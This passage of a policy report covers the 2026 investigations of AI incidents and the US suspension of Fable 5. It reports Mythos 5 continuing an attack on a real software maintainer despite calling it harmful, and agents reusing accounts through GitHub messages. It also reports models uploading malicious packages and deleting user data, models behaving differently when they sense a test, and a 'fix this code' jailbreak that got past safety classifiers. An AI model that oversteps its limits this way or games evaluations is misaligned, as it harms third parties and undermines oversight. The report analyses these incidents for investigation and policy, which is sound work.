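- Agents influenced one another. One left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### What a count of replays can establish

The first replay should change nothing, because its purpose is to find how often the behaviour returns. People tend to read too much into a count of zero. If the behaviour has a probability r of appearing in each run, the chance that n independent runs all come back clean is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate that would make this chance 5 percent:

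(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 clean replays, the upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/60, or 5 percent. A much lower rate can matter if people use the model heavily. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a service with 10,000 runs a day would have about ten events a day, yet 60 replays would have a 94 percent chance of showing none. Investigators would need about 3,000 clean replays to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

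The formula assumes that runs are independent and that their conditions match those of interest. Sixty replays from one saved transcript therefore provide good evidence about that transcript but little about a different task. The original AISI runs were not fully independent, because some agents picked up what others had left behind. The rate was 9 runs out of 43, or 21 percent. The 95 percent interval would be roughly 10 to 36 percent if the runs were independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than that.

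An event may have happened even if experts cannot reproduce it. The behaviour may be rare, the developer may have updated the model, a website may have changed, or whatever an earlier agent left behind may be gone. The model may also recognise the replay as a test and behave differently. Records of the original event are still evidence that it happened. In the AISI case, the malicious submission was on a public website, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. If replays do not reproduce the event, experts should lower their estimate of how likely it is to recur, but they should not change their finding about the original event unless the replays expose a fault in the logs.

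### Replaying the Mythos 5 attack

In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined the role of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They could not rerun the event exactly because it had taken place on the live internet and involved a real person. They restarted the task from the summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and used a simulator to produce plausible responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

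The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Some made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and others made it clearer that an attack would have real consequences. They ran 25 continuations of up to 50 turns at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

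After about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but its behavior did not change accordingly. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate at about 88 percent or more by the same 3/n rule. Officials should know that the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The results are hard to explain as a reasonable mistake, because the model could state the relevant facts when asked and still continued.

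When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three runs, and an agent should certainly obey such an instruction every time. But the prohibition also changed the model's conduct far more than facts did, which gives some support to the explanation that the model acted as it did because nobody had forbidden it. The comparison is imperfect because the new section also told the agent to undo its earlier actions.

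The team's preferred explanation is "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that leans towards whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the replies, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90 percent of Mythos 5's responses, was that a file showed the project used an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use one too. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers drew up the list from replies they had read, and another team might draw it up differently.

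Anthropic found much the same in its September work on a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to read it as a sign of a real system, which suggests that the context of the task distorted the original agent's reading.

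Each replay begins with an attack already under way, so the results show whether a model continues an attack but provide little evidence of how often it would start one. The researchers also removed the misleading word "personas" and similar language from every condition, including the one with no clarifications. This makes the test of the model's judgement fairer, but it means that no published figure measures the recurrence rate in the original situation.

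A single record can also make a model look more restrained than it usually is. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real. When investigators reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its restraint in the original incident may have been luck.

Järviniemi and colleagues next tested other models. In the main comparison, six of seven models, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The wording of the question affected this result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

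To see whether the problem went beyond one transcript, the team also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
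| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros should be interpreted differently. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well attack where the obstacles were lower. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mostly scope or harm. Its 300 runs without an attack are consistent with an attack rate of up to 1 percent if the runs are independent, but they include three runs on each of 100 challenges. If runs on the same challenge tend to have the same outcome, the upper bound is closer to 3 percent. The 8 percent rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text before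 the test was due to end in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Whether the models knew they were in a test

Such tests can overstate the danger if the model thinks it is in a simulation and attacks more freely than it would in the real world. They can also understate the danger if the model suspects that its alignment is being tested and behaves better than usual.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of the first problem. In 89 percent of its runs in the 100 challenges, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Its 32 percent is therefore hard to interpret. The researchers left the model out of the main analysis of the replayed incident for the same reason. They still advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has called its surroundings simulated, because Mythos 5 wrongly called its surroundings simulated in the real incident.

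The second problem makes the better behaviour of newer models harder to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of its runs, but much more often in the reasoning of later Anthropic models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have helped, whereas AISI cannot rule out that the later models behaved well because they recognised a test.

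The published experiments do not settle this, and the size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's recreation of a hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. In AISI's challenges, the rates were 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. The tasks and definitions of harm differed, but Anthropic's rates were roughly 30 and 100 times higher, so officials should be wary of any figure from a single test design.

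A better experiment would vary the model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's account of a later model, Mythos 5.2, lacks this measurement. The company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, but did little to estimate how much its behaviour changed or in which direction.

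### When the investigator has a stake

AISI was investigating a failure of its own test, and Anthropic a failure of its own product. AISI would look better if the model were mainly at fault, while Anthropic would benefit if the tester's configuration were to blame or if its newer models had already solved the problem. Their disagreement over the newer models matches these interests. That doesn't make either side wrong, but it is a good reason to want an opinion from a third party.

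AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, that some of its prompts were faulty, and that its staff caught the agent through general security monitoring because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the 35-page technical report that AISI produced within a week, but asked why AISI was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

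The two October investigations were also not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked. AISI's researchers used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify every result, although Opus 5 was one of the models under test. There is no evidence that this skewed the figures, but a cautious evaluator would still have people, or another company's model, regrade a sample.

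Without the developer, an investigation would lack evidence that nobody else has. Järviniemi and colleagues' main hypothesis was that training had caused the biased reasoning by rewarding convenient conclusions, but they could not test it because they lacked details of the training process. Anthropic, which has those details, looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

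It is better for the developer to supply the material and for outsiders to repeat the work. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for a separate review. The terms of such reviews matter greatly because the developer may be able to block publication. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another of its documents for METR. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms, and they would not have known about the review if Anthropic had suppressed it.

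### Estimating the consequences

Actual damage is a poor measure of how serious an incident was. AISI's incident caused no damage that it could find, but AISI judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Investigators therefore have to ask what would have followed if the maintainer had been less careful, and how often that would happen.

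Experts can roughly estimate how often the behaviour will succeed by multiplying four quantities: the number of runs per day, the share that resemble the conditions of the incident, the rate of the behaviour in those conditions, and the share of attempts that succeed. In an invented example, people start 10,000 agent runs a day, 10 percent resemble those conditions, the behaviour appears in 1 percent of those, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. That gives ten attempts a day and one success every two days. If each of the last three figures could be three times too high or too low, the answer ranges from one success in about eight weeks to more than 13 a day. An honest report includes that range and identifies the figure that would narrow it most if measured more precisely.

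The share of runs that resemble the incident is often the least reliable figure. AISI's agents had a hacking task, open internet access and no cyber classifiers. Anthropic considers the conduct in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. AISI said in August that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings. It would therefore be a serious mistake to multiply Mythos 5's 60 percent by the number of ordinary users.

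Severity is the harm from one successful attack, such as a stolen password or a hospital losing access to its records. Spread depends on how many other systems that first success exposes. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, 15 systems installed the malicious package, and the agent used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. A package that thousands of programs install automatically would have spread the attack to many more systems before anyone noticed.

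Experts should record separately whether the harm can be reversed. In another incident Anthropic described, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A backup can restore deleted records, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of downloaded data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly addresses reversible and irreversible threats under different claims.

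If the worry is that a person will misuse the model, investigators must also estimate how much it helps beyond tools that are already public. They can give the same task to two groups of similar skill, one with the model and one with only a search engine, existing hacking tools and rival models, and compare how many people succeed, how fast and at what cost. If 14 of 20 moderately skilled testers succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it, the model helps that group a lot, though it might not help experts. Officials weighing a reported jailbreak, such as the disputed one of Fable 5, need this comparison to estimate e, the share of the loss that a suspension would avert. The comparison matters less for a control incident, where the danger comes from what the agent does unprompted.

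### The report officials need

Xiyue asks for a level of confidence with each conclusion, but words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so the report needs a fixed scale. US intelligence agencies have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standard for written analysis:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
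| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and forbids analysts from combining the two in one sentence. An evaluator may think an explanation is likely but have low confidence in it because it rests on a single log. Its likelihood scale suits explanations better than rates because it has no term for one event in 1,000 runs, so the report should give recurrence as raw counts with an interval.

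On the evidence published so far, evaluators of the AISI incident might rate it very likely that biased reasoning contributed to Mythos 5's conduct. Their confidence would be moderate, because most of the support comes from simulated replays and the model's own words. They might rate it likely that the lack of an explicit prohibition contributed, and very unlikely that a reasonable mistake explains the conduct by itself. They would rate faulty prompts as a contributing cause in some runs but an insufficient one overall. Other evaluators could defend somewhat different ratings, and an official could use the scale to see how much they differ.

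The report's section on missing evidence would list how often Mythos 5 starts such an attack from the original, unedited conditions, details of its training, its behaviour outside hacking tasks, and METR's findings. Experts should estimate how long each item would take to obtain and identify which conclusion it might change. An official can then judge whether waiting is worth the risk.

Dissent belongs in the main text, with the dissenters' reasons. In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its doubt that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the bureau was right. In the AISI case, the main text would explain the disagreement over why newer models behaved better. An official considering whether to suspend Mythos 5 and let its users move to Mythos 5.1 would need to know about this disagreement, because the benefit of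 the move depends on whether the newer model is safer or only better at recognising when it is being tested.

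## How the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026

US officials had already made a decision of this kind in June 2026, about six weeks before the AISI test, when they suspended Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. They took little more than a day to decide. They feared that people could use a jailbreak to get hacking help that Anthropic had meant to block. Nobody alleged that the model had acted without instructions, so the case would not count as a control incident.

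### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the general public with cyber classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the release.

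Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the classifiers and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources who said the call had been about something else. A source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already seeking outside opinions on the model. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models.

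By Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles were discussing what to do. Officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The officials later described a long effort to persuade him. According to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026), Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came unexpectedly on Friday, with a 90-minute deadline. The accounts are compatible if much of the officials' effort took place before they called the company.

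The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to export either model anywhere in the world or to provide it to any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the regulations, US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign nationals, but an engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa is. The requirement would last until further notice, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's report of the letter.

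The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but by 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched them off for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), other companies had built the models into their own software, which gave their foreign employees access, so checking people at login would not have been enough. Anyone who knew how Anthropic served its customers could have predicted a complete shutdown, so it is fair to judge the letter as a halt order.

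### The dispute over the jailbreak

According to Anthropic, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A model has to find flaws before it can fix them, and a list of flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, examined Amazon's finding and judged the jailbreak easy.

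In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this code, which is more useful to an attacker than a list of bugs.

The government has not published a comparable account. The fullest public version was a post on X by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the administration and had previously been its AI "czar".

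| Question | Administration's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | Dangerous abilities; Sacks wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few minor, known flaws and exploit code for one of them |
| Could other models do the same? | No detailed public answer | Yes. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested wrote the same exploit code |
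| What happened when officials asked for a fix? | Amodei called the risk minor and refused, according to Sacks | The company had little warning and saw only verbal evidence |
| What should have followed? | A fix, or withdrawal of the model | Repairs while the model stayed available |

Anthropic's retests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. They do not show what would have happened if someone had used the same request on other code, with flaws that only the most capable models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability to find such flaws, but it was testing its own product and did not report in its post how many attempts it made. A better test would have been to give the jailbroken Fable 5 and rival models fresh code and compare what each found.

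The two sides disagreed mainly about the share of the loss that a suspension would avert, which is e in the earlier threshold formula. Suppose the suspension cost $200 million and the potential loss was $5 billion, both invented figures. If attackers could do 98 percent of the same damage with other models, suspending Fable 5 would avert at most $100 million, so it would cost more than it saved even if the danger were certain.

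The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

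Officials had been uneasy about the Glasswing partners for some weeks. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

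This history helps to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw it. Concern about who those partners were would have been a reason, and would also fit the government's later choice to restore Mythos 5 first to named American organisations. If this is right, the public argument about "fix this code" covered only part of the case. Investigators would have needed access logs to assess the rest, since replaying the jailbreak would not have helped.

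### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS can impose a control by public rule or by informing a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish it.

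Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned dealings with specific counterparties, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national. The public could read his letter only because Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

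The letter cited two main provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One, a regulation, covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Neither the letter nor any later public statement explains why a risk from a few countries' military intelligence services meant that a hospital in Canada needed a licence.

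The bar on foreigners inside the United States depends on the deemed-export rule, which counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an American company that gives controlled blueprints to a French engineer in California has legally exported them to France.

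The rule fits model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fairly well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology, but a customer does not obviously do so, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer gets only a reply. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the US House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, infers that the House thought existing law did not cover it.

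Commerce could make two arguments in response. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model output that helps someone build an attack tool. That would support a control on dangerous outputs, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. The Harvard essay considers the second argument, that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on many of Fable 5's outputs and so acquire some of the underlying technology. The essay answers that the regulations do not treat a release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

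Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary customers, but not about staff who handle the weights. One company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

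### What changed before access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, writing that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption applied to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after he had imposed it, and Fable 5 was available to the public again from 1 July.

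Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, though not enough to help an attacker. That assurance matters because, at a 1 percent failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. The new classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often.

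CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". That counts against the government's case that the old safeguards were inadequate. But the quotation comes from Anthropic, and the researchers could have thought the safeguards strong overall even if there was a gap in one place.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

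Anthropic's own list of promises was longer, offering the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to those models' safeguards, computing power for joint research, and prompt warning of significant jailbreaks. In an X post quoted by GovCon Wire, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

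Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily people can find the technique. Fable 5's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's retests are right. It would presumably score high on the fourth, since people ask models to fix code every day. Its score on the second is uncertain because tests on other code are lacking. Such a scale would have given officials and the company something more definite to debate on 12 June, although a developer should not score its own model.

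### Diagnosis and decision on 12 June

An accountable official made the decision, at least formally. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, issued the order in his own name, and in July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. It is less clear who settled the matter inside the administration. Bessent was Amazon's point of contact, although he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Four House members from both parties had to ask Lutnick who would decide whether access could return. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), on 18 June.

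The diagnosis is harder to find in the public record. Amazon had written a report, and Anthropic reviewed one that it believed was the basis of the order. By the time of the shutdown, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler told the committee the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He did not say that CAISI had tested this jailbreak before the order, and nothing else on the public record shows that it had. CAISI had about a day between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter, enough time to try a simple prompt but not to find out how far the technique extends.

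If Kessler meant the government's tests before the launch, his answer has another problem, because the government had reportedly approved the release after those tests. Something must have changed its assessment, and the known possibilities are Amazon's report and the suspicions about China. An official relying on either should have been able to explain in one page what the evidence was and how confident the experts were. National security might have prevented the government from publishing that page, but it could still have given Congress a classified version, which the four House members offered to accept.

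Kessler also said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. But the House members had asked about the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, and his answer does not settle whether Commerce could skip that process.

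Narrower options existed. The first letter could have included the exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff that came on 26 June. Leaving it out may have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards away from the model. Commerce could have let American Glasswing partners keep Mythos 5 from the start. It could also have asked Anthropic to send requests to fix code to Opus 4.8 until a new classifier was ready, which would have impaired one of Fable 5's main uses without affecting the others.

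Officials can fairly reply that, by Sacks's account, they first offered Amodei the chance to fix the problem and he refused. If that account is accurate, Anthropic bears some of the responsibility for what followed. But nobody can train and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so "fix it or withdraw it" amounted to an instruction to withdraw the model, unless officials would have accepted a temporary restriction and a date for the repair.

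### The case for acting fast

An official could still defend the order based on what was known that Friday. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had said that such abilities were too dangerous for general release. Now a simple request had got past a safeguard that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. The report came from Amazon, a technically competent company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong incentive to play the problem down.

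Under those conditions, the important unknown was how broad the jailbreak was. Suppose officials saw a 10 percent chance that it would unlock the model's full hacking ability, for which attackers had no substitute. Suspending the model would then have been the better choice, because the threshold in the earlier invented example was 7 percent. An attacker might learn the jailbreak over the weekend, while the government could restore the model at any time. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the argument in legal terms, with the government stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later.

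The suspension probably did more harm than officials assumed, however, because it also took Mythos away from defenders. Glasswing partners were using it to find and repair flaws before criminals found them, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Many signatories work for companies that use or compete with Anthropic's products, but they would also have to deal with the attacks.

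The argument from urgency also weakens with time. Urgency can justify a suspension over a weekend, while CAISI tries the technique on other code and compares the results with those from rival models, but it cannot by itself justify 18 days. An order that lapsed after, say, 72 hours unless Lutnick renewed it with written findings would have kept nearly all the benefit of speed and forced someone to produce the diagnosis. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the government create a central point for receiving reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and match its response to that severity (CNAS 2026).

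### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

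Critics of the June order therefore suspected that it was a second punishment. Their best evidence is that the government treated Anthropic differently from other laboratories. According to Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could do everything shown in Amazon's demonstration, and Jassy had warned about all the leading laboratories. Yet Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

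Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and some evidence supports him. The administration had worked with Anthropic on Glasswing since April and had reportedly approved Fable 5's release. Hegseth did not issue the order, and a source told Axios that people saw Bessent, who led the response, as "the more reasonable actor". The government also put some pressure on a rival, OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request, according to Spencer Fane. However, a request is much milder than an order backed by criminal penalties.

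Officials may also have had a technical reason for treating Anthropic differently. GPT-5.5 could match Amazon's demonstration, but they may have believed that it could not match the capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards restricted. The government has not published a comparison that would support this distinction. The four House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard, and requested the results if it had.

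Retaliation is possible but unproven on the public evidence, which shows much more clearly that distrust of the company affected the decision. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities damaged the government's trust and led to the controls. An official may reasonably consider whether a developer will cooperate, since a slow repair leaves the public exposed for longer. But a company's attitude on the phone is not evidence of what its model can do, and without a written diagnosis, outsiders cannot tell how much the company's attitude and the model's capabilities each influenced the decision.

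## Who has the legal power to halt an AI model

Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with export-control law because no American statute defines when the government may halt an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article, describes the United States as having enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for "when or by what standard" to use it. Legislators have since proposed several frameworks. Of the powers in the table, only the European Union's is both specific to AI and already law.

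| Power | Status | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Evidence required | How long a halt lasts | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 90–93 | Law | The Commission's AI Office, with independent experts | European Commission | A halt must be "necessary and appropriate" | No set limit | Commission; EU courts |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | Law, but lawyers dispute its reach | No set body | Commerce Secretary | No published standard for AI models | Until Commerce lifts it | Commerce; courts, on narrow grounds |
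| Executive Order 14409 | In force, with no power to halt | NSA, if the developer takes part | The developer | None | No halt | Not applicable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | CISA | Homeland Security Secretary | A "covered incident" has occurred | No set limit | The Secretary; a federal appeals court |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | Proposed, under revision | The government, which must prove its case | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably as the court orders | Presumably a higher court |
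| California's recommendations | Proposed | Licensed auditors and state agencies | State officials | An emergency | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Law, but general | No set body | Ministers | A serious emergency and an urgent need | 30 days, renewable | Parliament; courts |

Only the British power, which Parliament wrote for floods, epidemics and attacks, expires by itself.

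### The European Union

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, makes the European Commission the supervisor of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's AI Office does the daily work. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

The Act separates diagnosis from decision more clearly than any of the American proposals. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can't order anything itself. After informing a board of member states' representatives, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to.

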